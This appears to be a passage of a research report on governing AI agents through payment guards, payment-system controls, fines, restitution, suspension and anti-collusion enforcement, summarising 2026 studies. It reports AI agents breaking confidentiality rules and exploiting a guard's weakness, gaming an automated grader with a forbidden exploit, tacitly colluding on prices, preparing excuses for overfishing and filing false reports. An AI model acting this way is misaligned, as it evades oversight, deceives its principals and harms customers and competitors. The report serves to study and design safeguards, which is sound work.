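Some of these tools already handle real purchases. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, uses credentials in production to identify each running program. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes an agent buying a cup of coffee, with a verifiable record of the consumer's instructions. It also covers a Mastercard product launched in June 2026 that lets a business give its agents credentials, specify what they may buy and cap their spending. Mastercard enforces the limits at the point of payment and records each transaction. In a pilot in Singapore,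 an agent used the product to buy digital services. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, called the market a patchwork in its early days. Visa announced in November that more than 140 participants had joined an expanded programme for testing agents' payments.

Common standards are mostly still on paper:

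- Visa, Mastercard and Ant International have started work on shared ways to identify and verify agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026).
- The card-standards body EMVCo has proposed a service for registering and retrieving what a consumer authorised, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* reports.
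- For longer chains, *AIP* (2026) proposes a token that combines an agent's identity with a record of how its authority narrowed at each step. IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026) is a draft with a similar aim.
- *Provable Authority* would check an agent's request against the same organisational record that determines what human employees may approve.

So a hospital that wants to control a chain of agents today must either require its suppliers by contract to use a common format or keep the chain short.

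### How a guard decides

A guard between the buying agent and the bank would first identify the agent and find its permission. It would then work out what the request would do, in this case send $34,000 to a particular company, and compare that with the permission. Next, it would check whether the hospital had withdrawn the permission or another agent had used it up. It would complete these checks before allowing the payment, refusing it or referring it to a person.

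Zhou and Zhang express the aim as a condition on two sets. Let P be all the effects that the approved permission allows, and let E be all the effects that the credentials and guards allow in practice. The restrictions survive if

E ⊆ P,

which means that everything the system lets through is also something the principal allowed. In the glove example, P contains one payment of up to $40,000 to an approved supplier, while E contains payments of up to $50,000 to anyone. Checking the supplier list, lowering the limit and counting the orders would bring E inside P. E can also be too small. If the hospital approves a new supplier and nobody updates the guard's list, the guard will refuse permitted orders.

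Working out E is difficult because an agent can often reach the same result by several routes. A guard on the hospital's ordering system will not detect an order placed through the supplier's website. ceLLMate, a research system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, intercepts the browser's requests and links them to actions such as making a purchase. These links need maintenance because a tool may begin to send data to an outside company without any change to its name or the way an agent calls it.

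A guard must also separate information from authority. An agent can take a price from a supplier's website, but a statement on the same site that the supplier is approved shouldn't change the hospital's list of approved suppliers. Zhou and Zhang propose recording what each source has the authority to decide, so that a staff directory can supply an address but can't add a recipient.

To avoid many refusals, an agent should look for an adequate plan that needs only the permissions it already has before it asks for more. For the gloves, that plan is to buy from the approved supplier for $40,000.

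### The POLIS study

POLIS is a research programme that tests how rules and their enforcement affect AI agents. Its first paper, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), appeared in August and compared six ways of stating or enforcing a single rule.

In each episode, an AI model planned a task that involved a confidential file. Either a specialist in the model's own organisation or one at another organisation could do the work. The file could leave the organisation only with approval or, in some cases, after an authorised removal of its sensitive contents. Using the outside specialist without approval was always worth 10 points. The researchers increased the pressure to break the rule by lowering the value of using the inside specialist from 10 points to 8, 5 and 2. Asking for approval and then using the outside specialist was worth 9 points, so a violation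 never earned more than one point above the best permitted route.

The 96 scenarios combined six fields of work, such as law and procurement, with the four levels of pressure and four types of situation. In the first type, the inside specialist was good enough. In the second, the tempting route plainly broke the rule. In the third, the file could leave after the authorised removal. In the fourth, ordinary processing could give the file a more permissive label even though nobody had lifted the original restriction.

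Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) ran every scenario under each of the six arrangements, for a total of 2,304 episodes. A conventional program, not another AI model, determined whether the file had left in breach of the original restriction.

| Arrangement | Violations | Tasks completed within the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 of 384 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
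| Short written rule | 27 of 384 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed written rule | 0 of 384 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed written rule plus the original permission | 7 of 384 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 of 384 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 of 384 | 367 (95.6%) |

When the models were not told of any rule, violations rose from none at the lowest pressure to 20.8% at the highest. These figures therefore measure how attractive the forbidden route was, not how often the models disobeyed.

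All 22 failures of the label-checking guard occurred in the 96 episodes where the label could change. The guard worked as intended, but it relied on information that the agent's own work could alter. The guard that checked the original permission had no violations in the matching 96 episodes, and it still let files leave after approval or an authorised removal.

DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral for four, while the other two models had none. More capable models weren't necessarily safer. In a follow-up with difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule in 25% of episodes under the label-checking guard.

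There were no violations with either the detailed written rule or the better guard. The models never attempted a forbidden transfer under the written rule, but they did in 51 episodes with the guard, which blocked every attempt. After a block, the model could try something else. It completed the task within the rule in 44 of the 51 episodes and didn't finish in the other seven. The label-checking guard blocked attempts in 32 episodes, but in eight of them the model later broke the rule.

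Despite the two zeros, a company with a detailed written rule still has reason to pay for a guard. When Abdullah X varied the wording of the tasks over 1,152 further episodes, the violation rate was 1.7% with the detailed written rule and still zero with the better guard. The seven violations in the main study when the models also received the original permission are another sign that small changes to instructions matter. A company can use both, so that the rule keeps attempts rare and the guard blocks any that remain.

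The models given written rules and those under guards also had different information, so the gap between 0 and 22 reflects what the models knew as well as how the rule was enforced. The detailed rule told the models that ordinary processing doesn't remove a restriction. The models under the label-checking guard didn't receive that explanation, but they learned what the guard checked.

The workflow was small and artificial. Episodes lasted at most six actions, and only the planning agent was an AI model. The program marked the task as complete once that agent handed over the file, so the study can't show what a second agent would have done with it. Abdullah X deliberately built the weakness into the label-checking guard, so the study shows that some models will use such a weakness without being told to look for one, but not how many real guards have it. The better guard had a complete and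 correct record of the original permission, which a hospital with three separate logs lacks. Zero violations in 384 episodes is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, which could mean nearly 1,000 violations in 100,000 equally tempting orders.

A separate experiment tested whether knowing their limit changes how agents behave. Four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and the system capped each request at 30. Agents that needed less than 30 requested exactly 30 twice in 512 decisions when the cap was hidden, and 23 times when it was shown. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero. The effect was small, but a hospital that tells its agent about a $40,000 limit should probably add that the limit isn't a target.

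The study's model calls cost about $3 for all 5,280 episodes, so any company can afford to run a similar test on its own guard.

### Payment systems as a point of control

The hospital can put a guard on its own payments, but a public authority may want to restrain agents whose owners have no interest in restraining them. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that payment systems are a promising place to do this. The post appeared on the Bank's staff blog, which doesn't represent its official views.

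Much AI regulation targets the computing power companies need to train large models. Denton proposes controlling agents' access to money, which could still work after a model has been released. An agent that can make payments can hire people, rent computers and buy advertising. Payments are easy to count, and most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and financial messaging systems that can monitor and block them. Governments already use these institutions to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. Withdrawing an agent's access could therefore work as an off switch, even when its software runs in several countries.

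Denton lists five possible measures:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control;
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents reach financial services;
- limits on the purpose, number or value of an agent's payments;
- systems that flag unusual payments and refer them to someone;
- powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

People would keep their existing freedom to spend, and authorities could relax the rules for agents if the fears proved exaggerated. The blog post describes how a *Washington Post* journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. A $20 limit would have stopped the purchase, whereas registration would only have helped to identify the agent afterwards.

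The off switch has limits even when everyone uses the regulated system. Zhou and Zhang note that cancelling an agent's credential doesn't cancel a payment it has already submitted. Nobody can recall information it has already sent, either. Payment controls also miss harm that involves no payment, such as sending a file, which was the violation in the POLIS scenarios. A cap on each wallet does little if one company can register 100 wallets, so the authority would have to add up spending by legal owner. That requires the kind of link between agents and owners that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

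Privacy is a more serious objection here than for ordinary card payments. A card statement may show that someone spent $60 at a pharmacy, but the instruction to the agent may also name the illness. AP2 and Mastercard's specification reduce the exposure by showing each company only the parts of the record it needs. This limits what a merchant can learn about the buyer, but it offers less protection against an authority that can demand the records from everyone involved, and EMVCo's proposed service would make instructions retrievable after the purchase. An authority that only wants to cap spending needs the owner, the amount and the payee, so it has no good reason to collect the rest.

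Control over payments would also give a few companies a lot of power. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what purchasing software may do. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its working group on agents' payments. Mastercard also sells products in the market whose rules it is helping to write. It has declined to support one-time virtual card numbers as a way for agents to pay, preferring its own Agent Pay or an equivalent, and it sees an opportunity to charge new fees.

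Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, replies that open standards keep agents' payments from becoming locked into proprietary systems. This is a good argument for common formats, since otherwise each company would have its own private system. But being able to switch easily between two card networks doesn't help a merchant if both refuse its agent. A network that can exclude agents should have to publish its reasons and offer an appeal.

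Some legitimate purchases will be refused. An agent booking a holiday may pay an airline, a hotel and a car-hire firm within minutes after a single approval, which can look like fraud to a bank. The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay* gives this example and describes a score, now being tested in the United States, that estimates how likely it is that an agent started a payment. The score is meant to help banks approve such purchases. But Denton's plan to treat agents and people differently is harder to carry out if a bank has to estimate who is paying, because it will sometimes apply the agents' limits to a person. Wrongly blocking a payment for medicine could be dangerous, so essential purchases need a quick way to reach a human.

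Some agents will avoid the system. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, explains that an agent can't simply become a bank's customer, because the bank has to check identities and open an account. On public blockchains, software can already control a wallet and trade without those steps. Denton acknowledges this but expects most important purchases to remain in the regulated system for now. Agents that earn or hold cryptocurrency also have to use an exchange when they need ordinary money. This reply is convincing for a hospital supplier that wants dollars in its bank account, but weaker for an agent that buys computing power from a seller who accepts cryptocurrency, since neither side may need to convert it soon. Strict rules for registered wallets would also give more sellers a reason to accept cryptocurrency.

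Payment limits are therefore easiest to justify when the principal sets them. The hospital can cap its own agent's spending without giving anyone new powers, and it can lift the cap in an epidemic. Public registration and a power to cut agents off would also cover agents whose owners set no limits, but they carry most of the risks to privacy and competition. It would make sense to apply these measures first to agents that move large sums, because their harmful payments do the most damage and their owners can handle the paperwork most easily.

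## How AI agents respond to fines, suspension and restitution

Guards and payment limits stop only the violations that someone foresaw. When a bad order gets past them, enforcement has to come afterwards, and legislators designed the usual penalties for people. Kolt doubts that these penalties would deter AI agents, which do not by default value money or personal freedom. Kolt cites the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

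Kolt expects that it would backfire if developers tried to give agents more human motives. A desire for money would create conflicts of interest, and an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. The ability to switch an agent off is one of the principal's main protections.

This is a strong argument against treating software like a convicted person. But a penalty can still change what an agent does through three channels:

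- **Text.** The agent reads about the penalty. If its instructions are to save its employer's money, a fine on the employer counts as a cost.
- **Score.** The penalty lowers the agent's result on its task. An agent that has to catch as many fish as possible does worse if someone takes the fish back.
- **Owner.** The owner pays, and then rewrites the agent's instructions, limits its authority or replaces it.

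Penalties on an agent's owner work regardless of the agent's goals. Kolt notes that corporations are similarly hard to punish because they can't be jailed, but fines can still influence the people who run them. In experiments, it is harder to separate the effect of a penalty's wording from the effect of the lower score, because researchers don't usually retrain the model during a simulation and it learns about the lower score by reading it.

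### When a fine works as a price

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the text channel. Twelve language models played "Penny", a purchasing assistant at a fictional company. An employee asked Penny which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. Two suppliers held ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management. They charged $5,200 and $5,800, took at least a week to deliver and had worse reviews than the three uncertified suppliers, which charged between $2,800 and $3,100 and delivered within three days. Penny's instructions were to find good value, but they also included a note from the legal department about a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000.

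The researchers worded the note in three ways. The command version said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers. The neutral version said only that the state had enacted a regulation. The optional version added that the regulation wasn't mandatory and the company could still use any supplier. The researchers combined each wording with four levels of enforcement and ran each combination 25 times per model.

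Breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. The agents read only that an audit was "unlikely but possible", "possible" or "likely", but Okamoto and colleagues treated these as chances of about 20%, 50% and 80%. Multiplying these chances by the fines of $2,400, $4,800 and $7,200 gives expected fines of $480, $2,400 and $5,760. By the deterrence condition, the small fine is far too low, the medium one is just enough and the large one is more than enough.

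These are some of the results, as the percentage of trials in which the agent recommended a certified supplier:

| Model and wording | No fine mentioned | Small fine, audit unlikely | Medium fine, audit possible | Large fine, audit likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, command | 100 | 34 | 86 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B, command | 100 | 48 | 96 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, command | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
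| Grok 4.1 Fast, neutral | 60 | 8 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, neutral | 96 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, optional | 0 | 74 | 100 | 100 |

Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the command when nobody mentioned a fine, but only 34% of the time when the note included a small, unlikely one. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's (2000) study of daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres began fining them for it. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra childcare, whereas before they had felt obliged to be on time.

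The parallel is inexact because late parents had to pay, whereas Penny read that the company would probably escape an audit. The experiment introduced the fine and the low odds of detection together, so it can't show which changed Gemini's behaviour.

Five of the twelve models still obeyed the command every time when the fine was small, although Okamoto and colleagues write in their summary that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models. With the optional wording, the same fine raised compliance. GPT-OSS-120B went from 0% to 74%, presumably because the fine was the only strong sign that the choice of supplier mattered. A fine seems to give an agent a reason to comply when it has no other, and to weaken a reason that was already sufficient.

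Across all twelve combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. These figures understate how obedient the models were, because in a third of the combinations the models were told that certification was optional. With the command alone, the published rates average between 77% and 100%.

Larger fines restored compliance in most models, but they came with a higher chance of an audit. The study therefore doesn't test the cheapest combination in Becker's model, an enormous fine with very rare checks. The evidence that the penalty's name matters is also weak. At the medium level, Gemini complied in 64% of trials when the payment was called a "fine" in the note and 28% when it was called a "charge", which fits the idea of a price. But it complied in 60% when the word was "surcharge". With 25 trials per combination, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

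Nobody in the simulation paid a fine, so it did not test whether fines lead owners to fix their agents. With the small fine, each violation would earn the company an average of $1,920, leaving it no financial reason to fix its agent. With the large fine, each violation would cost the company an average of $3,360, yet Gemini still broke the neutrally worded rule 14% of the time. The company would lose about $47,000 over 100 orders, which is a good reason to switch models or rewrite the rule as a command.

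The size of the fine and what the agent is told about it are separate decisions. A public authority should set the fine high enough to influence the owner. The owner can then give the agent a plain command without mentioning the amount, as Okamoto and colleagues recommend for models like Gemini and Gemma. An agent that can search the web may still find the amount, so leaving it out does not replace a guard.

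### News, managers and deadlines

News of actual enforcement had a large effect. In one version, the employee mentioned that the company's Austin office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar order. With the neutral wording and the small fine, this raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. It barely changed the compliance of GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model. Okamoto and colleagues describe this as news about a peer company, but the Austin office belonged to Penny's own company, and its fine was twice the one in the note. Penny could infer that audits do happen, that fines were larger than the note suggested and that the legal department was watching.

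An authority that publishes its fines might get more compliance from the same number of audits. Visible failures to enforce a rule can reduce compliance. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a large group of mathematical agents at Google DeepMind, some of which used a forbidden exploit to get proofs past an automated grader. Other agents saw these proofs enter the shared library and concluded that the ban in their instructions would not be enforced. Some also saw that honest work wasted computing power while the cheating agents ranked highest. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and reported the problem, for example by filing bug reports.

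Agents can also respond to reputation when their employer's is at stake. With neutral wording and no fine, average compliance was 94% when Penny's instructions mentioned that local groups had criticised companies without certified suppliers, and 69% when the instructions left this out.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) found that offering language models a career inducement made them yield less to pressure. The models played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated figures in a client's accounts, such as the allowance for customers who won't pay. When someone objected to an estimate without giving new evidence, the models often gave way to the partner in charge, to colleagues and to a reviewer from another firm, but most resisted the client's finance chief. When the partner or the finance chief added an inducement, such as a job with the client, the models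 changed their estimates less and described the offer as a threat to their independence. This fits Kolt's view that AI agents lack self-interest. The models seem to have treated the offer as information about the person making it.

Other text in the instructions could outweigh even a large fine. In another version of the toner experiment, the company's board ordered departments to minimise costs and to accept fines when the expected fine was lower than the extra cost of complying. When the fine was large, the expected fine was more than twice that extra cost, so Penny should have chosen a certified supplier. Five models, including Grok and Gemini, did so in at most 4% of trials. They appear to have followed the general message about costs without comparing the two amounts, so raising the fine further might not have helped.

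Deadline pressure had the strongest effect. With the neutral wording and the small fine, it reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less, and ten of the twelve to zero. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that urgency undermines compliance in every model, but the employee's message also named both certified suppliers and ruled them out as too slow, which left Penny with no supplier that was both compliant and acceptable. The best response was probably to name no supplier and refer the request to a person, but the researchers excluded trials without a named supplier from the results. Adding an instruction to obey the law "regardless of user request" brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, while the next best model reached only 45%. The researchers recommend sending rushed requests to a human reviewer.

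In 96% of the 6,743 violations, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule, the audit or the fine before it recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. A monitor that reads the replies could catch most of these. The share of violations that mentioned none of these varied from 1.6% to 7.4% between models, and two of the more compliant models had the highest rates. Neutrally asking the agent to double-check its answer also helped, and is easier than imposing a penalty. Kimi K2.5 corrected 62% of its violations this way, but only 20% if the employee had earlier mentioned a tight budget.

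All these results come from one simulated purchase, in which the agent only made a recommendation. They changed little when the purchase was safety equipment such as fire extinguishers instead of toner, but they might differ for rules on privacy or labour. Companies can download and run ten of the models themselves, and none was among the newest and most capable. Rather than rely on these percentages, a firm can more safely run its own agent through the same purchase with and without the fine.

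### Taking back the gain

Penalties that reduce an agent's score or resources don't reliably improve its behaviour. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a game in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot and can then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raises people's final contributions by about twelve tokens, but it lowered language models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Among the models, higher contributors also received more punishment.

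*Reading the Room* (2026) placed agents in a simulated community where they had to work out which habits were real norms. It then changed the pointless habits so that copying them used up the agent's limited text budget. A competent newcomer would have dropped those habits and kept the norm, but the strongest model's performance fell by more than half on both the norm and its actual task.

Restitution can work without the agent learning anything. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 study, put language-model agents in charge of a shared fishery. They cooperated until the researchers added one greedy outsider, which emptied the lake within two or three rounds. Social pressure didn't prevent this. When the agents could immediately return an offender's catch to the lake by majority vote, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or delaying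 the return was less effective.

An example shows why speed could matter so much. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double in weight. If the lake starts full, and four agents take 10 tons each while an outsider takes 50, only 10 tons are left.

- If the outsider's catch goes back at once, 60 tons remain and the lake is full again next month.
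- If it goes back a month later, the 10 tons have grown to 20 and the lake holds 70.
- If the others expel the outsider but don't recover the catch, they start the month with 20 tons, half of what they usually take.

Expulsion prevents further offences but does not repair the damage already done. Immediate restitution repairs that damage and leaves the offender with no gain, even if it tries again repeatedly.

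The experiment had only eight runs per condition, in a single game. *Social Priors* (2026) independently supports its starting point, finding that one agent trained to be antisocial was enough to break cooperation in a similar fishery. That agent prepared its excuses before it overfished and later called its behaviour "unintentional and not a pattern". The lake collapsed a month later. Conversation can still help somewhat, since two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it in the restitution study.

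Fish are also unusually easy to return. A hospital can cancel a glove order before delivery and recover the payment, but it can't take back a leaked confidential file or undo forced labour. In the fishery, the agents had to know who had overfished before they could vote, but other violations may stay hidden. If some do, a violator who only has to return the gain when caught still profits on average, so an authority needs an additional penalty on the owner.

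### When enforcement stops

Enforcement can end when budgets run out or inspectors move on, so it matters whether agents keep following the rules without it. The evidence from language models is indirect. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town in which agents had to break traffic rules to escape a fire. Agents using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, broke the rules at 5% of opportunities close to a traffic officer and 65% far from one. Officers deterred violations only nearby, since agents at an exit without an officer broke the rules as often as in a run with no officers.

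The next morning, the commuter agents broke the rules only 4% to 9% of the time, about the same as after a fire with no officers. Yehia and colleagues conclude that the officers' influence didn't last, but elsewhere in the paper they say it persisted. Their figures can't show which is right, because the fire was out and the commuters had little reason to run a red light.

AI agents may persist in breaking rules longer than in following them. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents earned a reward for accepting what a rule told them to reject. After the researchers stopped the reward without telling them, pairs using GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, still colluded in 78% of episodes, compared with 83% while the reward continued. Pairs using DeepSeek or Gemini models colluded every time. But agents with a record of following the rule switched almost immediately when a new rule allowed what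 the old one had forbidden.

Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion completely. A sanction that only removes the gain may therefore fail if the agent can still read about its past violations. Similarly, parents at the daycare centres continued to come late after the fine was abolished. An owner can wipe an agent's memory, but the agent then also forgets any penalty it received.

### Suspension and a way back

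Suspension stops an agent from doing further harm even if the threat of it doesn't deter the agent, but there is a danger of suspending the wrong one. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated a social media market, competing chatbots and a fishery. Agents could report one another for breaking rules, and a single report permanently removed its target. Half of the agents had learned bad behaviour from unrelated training data, such as harmful advice. In the social media and chatbot simulations, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the reporting system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

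Having a small AI model check each report before removing anyone gave better results in every setting. Removing agents whose reports failed the check was riskier, because it punished an honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of false reports. The most dependable design kept a reliability score for each agent:

reliability = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of accurate reports, f is the number of false ones and k sets how heavily false reports count. Reports from agents with low scores carry less weight. If k is 3, an agent starts at 67%, falls to 33% after one false report and to 17% after two. It needs four accurate reports to climb back to 60% after the first mistake, but thirteen after the second. This design ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Removal itself remained permanent, however, so a good agent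 that lost its place had no way back.

The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that societies of agents need proportional, reversible sanctions, not simply more punishment. There is a precedent among people in the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues report in *Learning from regulatory failure* that her principle of restorative justice helps inexperienced groups create wiser enforcement systems.

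*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a practical system of sanctions for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Because some agents have no memory between tasks, they and their operators can look up the rules and the agent's current status. The system tries to distinguish broken agents, which make random errors, from hostile ones, whose errors follow a pattern. At the more serious levels of sanction, it notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix the problem and put it back to work.

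Checking whether a purchasing agent's errors are random may be a poor way to tell whether it is hostile. An agent that buys gloves for a hospital would make the same mistake every time if its list of approved suppliers were out of date, and it would look hostile. The hospital should check the agent's instructions and data before deciding what went wrong.

The hospital could respond to a first bad order by cancelling it, recovering the payment and requiring human approval for new suppliers until the agent has placed, say, 50 correct orders. If the problem recurred, the hospital could suspend the agent's power to pay but still let it compare prices and draft orders. Nurses would continue to get gloves, and the purchasing company would have a reason to repair its agent. The record of violations should follow the purchasing company as well as the agent. Otherwise the company could escape a suspension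 by starting an identical copy of the agent under a new name.

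## Enforcing competition rules on agents that set prices and output

A hospital can tell from an invoice whether its agent bought gloves from an unlisted supplier, but not whether the glove makers' own agents have stopped competing with each other. Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices high or divide a market without an explicit agreement. They can do this without communicating, because each can watch what the others do and respond. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) gave early evidence that AI agents collude this way. Its pricing agents, given harmless-sounding instructions in everyday language, quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly because they avoided price wars.

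High prices don't prove collusion, since costs may have risen or demand may be strong. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by how firms would react to being undercut. Two agents charging a high price are colluding only if each would respond to undercutting by the other with price cuts that make it unprofitable. An investigator can't see that reaction if nobody has undercut anyone. Competition law mostly prohibits agreements, so investigators look for emails and meetings, which tacit collusion doesn't produce.

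*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the market conditions that favour collusion: a few firms that meet repeatedly and can observe one another, large shared gains, high barriers to entry, and a credible way to punish a firm that stops colluding.

### Two firms and two kinds of glove

Economists often study collusion in a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and total supply sets the price. Suppose two companies make both nitrile and latex gloves and let AI agents decide how much to produce. The first company can make a case of nitrile gloves for $40 and a case of latex gloves for $50. The second has the opposite costs. For each kind of glove,

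price = $100 − (total cases ÷ 2).

If each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given the other's output, it makes about 47 cases of the glove that costs it less to produce and 27 of the other. Hospitals pay about $63 a case, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the glove that costs it less, it can sell 60 cases at $70 and earn $1,800. Dividing the market this way earns each firm an extra $356 a round, while hospitals get fewer gloves and pay about a tenth more per case.

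This division can last without an agreement. If the first firm broke it by also making latex gloves, it would profit most by making 20 cases. That would lower their price to $60, and the first firm would earn an extra $200 while the second lost $600. But if the second firm then went back to competing on both products, the first would lose $356 in every later round. The first firm therefore does better to stay out of the latex market as long as it values each round at least 36% as much as the one before.

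### Warnings, fines and suspensions in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested enforcement in a market with these costs and prices. They built on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which language-model agents had divided such a market without communicating. In the new experiment, they told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agent saw recent prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and kept its own notes from round to round, but it couldn't message its rival.

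Enforcement began with an ordinary computer program that read the public market data every round. It looked for four signs:

- the firms changed their output sharply in the same direction;
- their outputs stayed unusually close together for several rounds;
- one firm dominated a product;
- a firm concentrated on one product.

The researchers fixed the thresholds in advance. They preferred to miss some collusion in the early rounds than to raise many false alarms.

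A second program imposed the consequences, but only those set out in a document published before the first round. The lightest was a warning, which cost the firm nothing. A fine took 35% of the firm's profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program could suspend a firm, barring it from producing anything for a fixed number of rounds, such as five.

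Firms could also recover from each sanction. Warnings and suspensions expired. A firm earned a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market looked competitive, and could use it to lower its fine by one level. In every round, each agent received a notice of its own status, its rival's status and what it could do to recover. The program recorded all of this in a log that it could add to but not change.

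The deterrence condition, that the expected fine must exceed the gain from breaking the rule, guided the design. In the glove market, a 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. A firm gains $356 by dividing the market, so the fine outweighs the gain if the firm has at least a 56% chance of paying it in a given round. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives. In one, the agents had no rule. In the other, their instructions banned them from coordinating output, restricting it to raise prices, or specialising in some products while leaving others to the rival. The instructions warned that someone might monitor the agents' decisions, but breaking the ban had no consequences. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each played against a copy of itself and against both of the others. This made six pairings,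 and each was run 15 times under every condition.

The researchers then graded how far the firms had divided the market in each run. In the competitive outcome, each firm devotes 64% of its output to its cheaper product. A run counted as severe if, for instance, either firm devoted more than about 84% to one product.

| Division of the market | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
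| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

With enforcement, severe division fell from 45 of 90 runs to 5. With the written ban, it fell only to 40, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Enforcement improved the average grade in all six configurations, whereas the effect of the ban depended on the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ban lowered Grok's average from 3.2 to 2.4 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.9 to 3.6.

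Reading about the fines was not enough to make the agents comply. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs passed without any enforcement. It also turned down 244 requests for a suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough. The two firms' combined profit averaged $79,829 per run with no rule, $76,711 with the ban and $66,815 with enforcement. The fines themselves account for part of the drop under enforcement. Frequent correction seems to account for much of the system's effect, so an authority that copied the system should expect to keep having to correct the agents.

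It is less clear that buyers would benefit. The grades measure how the firms split the products, and firms can specialise while prices stay low. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both glove makers did that, each specialising in a different kind, their market would count as severely divided. But hospitals could buy 85 cases of each kind at $57.50, below the competitive price of $63.

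The profit figures raise the same doubt. One published notice is from round 25, so the runs lasted at least 25 rounds and pairs with no rule earned at most $3,193 a round between them. Two competing firms would have earned $2,889 together, and a perfect division would have brought in $3,600. The agents therefore captured less than half of the available gain, and possibly none of it. The notice shows a penalty rate of 100% and a latest fine of $1,442, which is almost what a competing firm earns in a round. Some firms may have been fined when they weren't profiting from collusion.

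It is also hard to tell which part of the system worked, because the experiment had no condition with regular notices but no fines. The notices advised agents to diversify across products, so an agent that followed the advice would have improved its grade even if the fines had no effect on it. The written ban had also prohibited specialising, with little effect, which suggests that a general instruction wasn't enough.

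Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified market, which has two firms, leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. They also expect that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, for example by specialising just enough to avoid a flag. They chose the size of the fines and the rules on credits after trial runs in the same market, then locked these settings before collecting their results. A market with different costs would probably need different settings.

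### Why the written ban failed here

A detailed written rule was enough to prevent violations in the main POLIS study, where an agent could check whether it had approval before sending a file. A glove maker's agent can't check a decision to produce 60 cases in the same way. Whether 60 cases amount to market division depends on what the rival makes and on what both firms would make if they competed, which nobody has told the agent.

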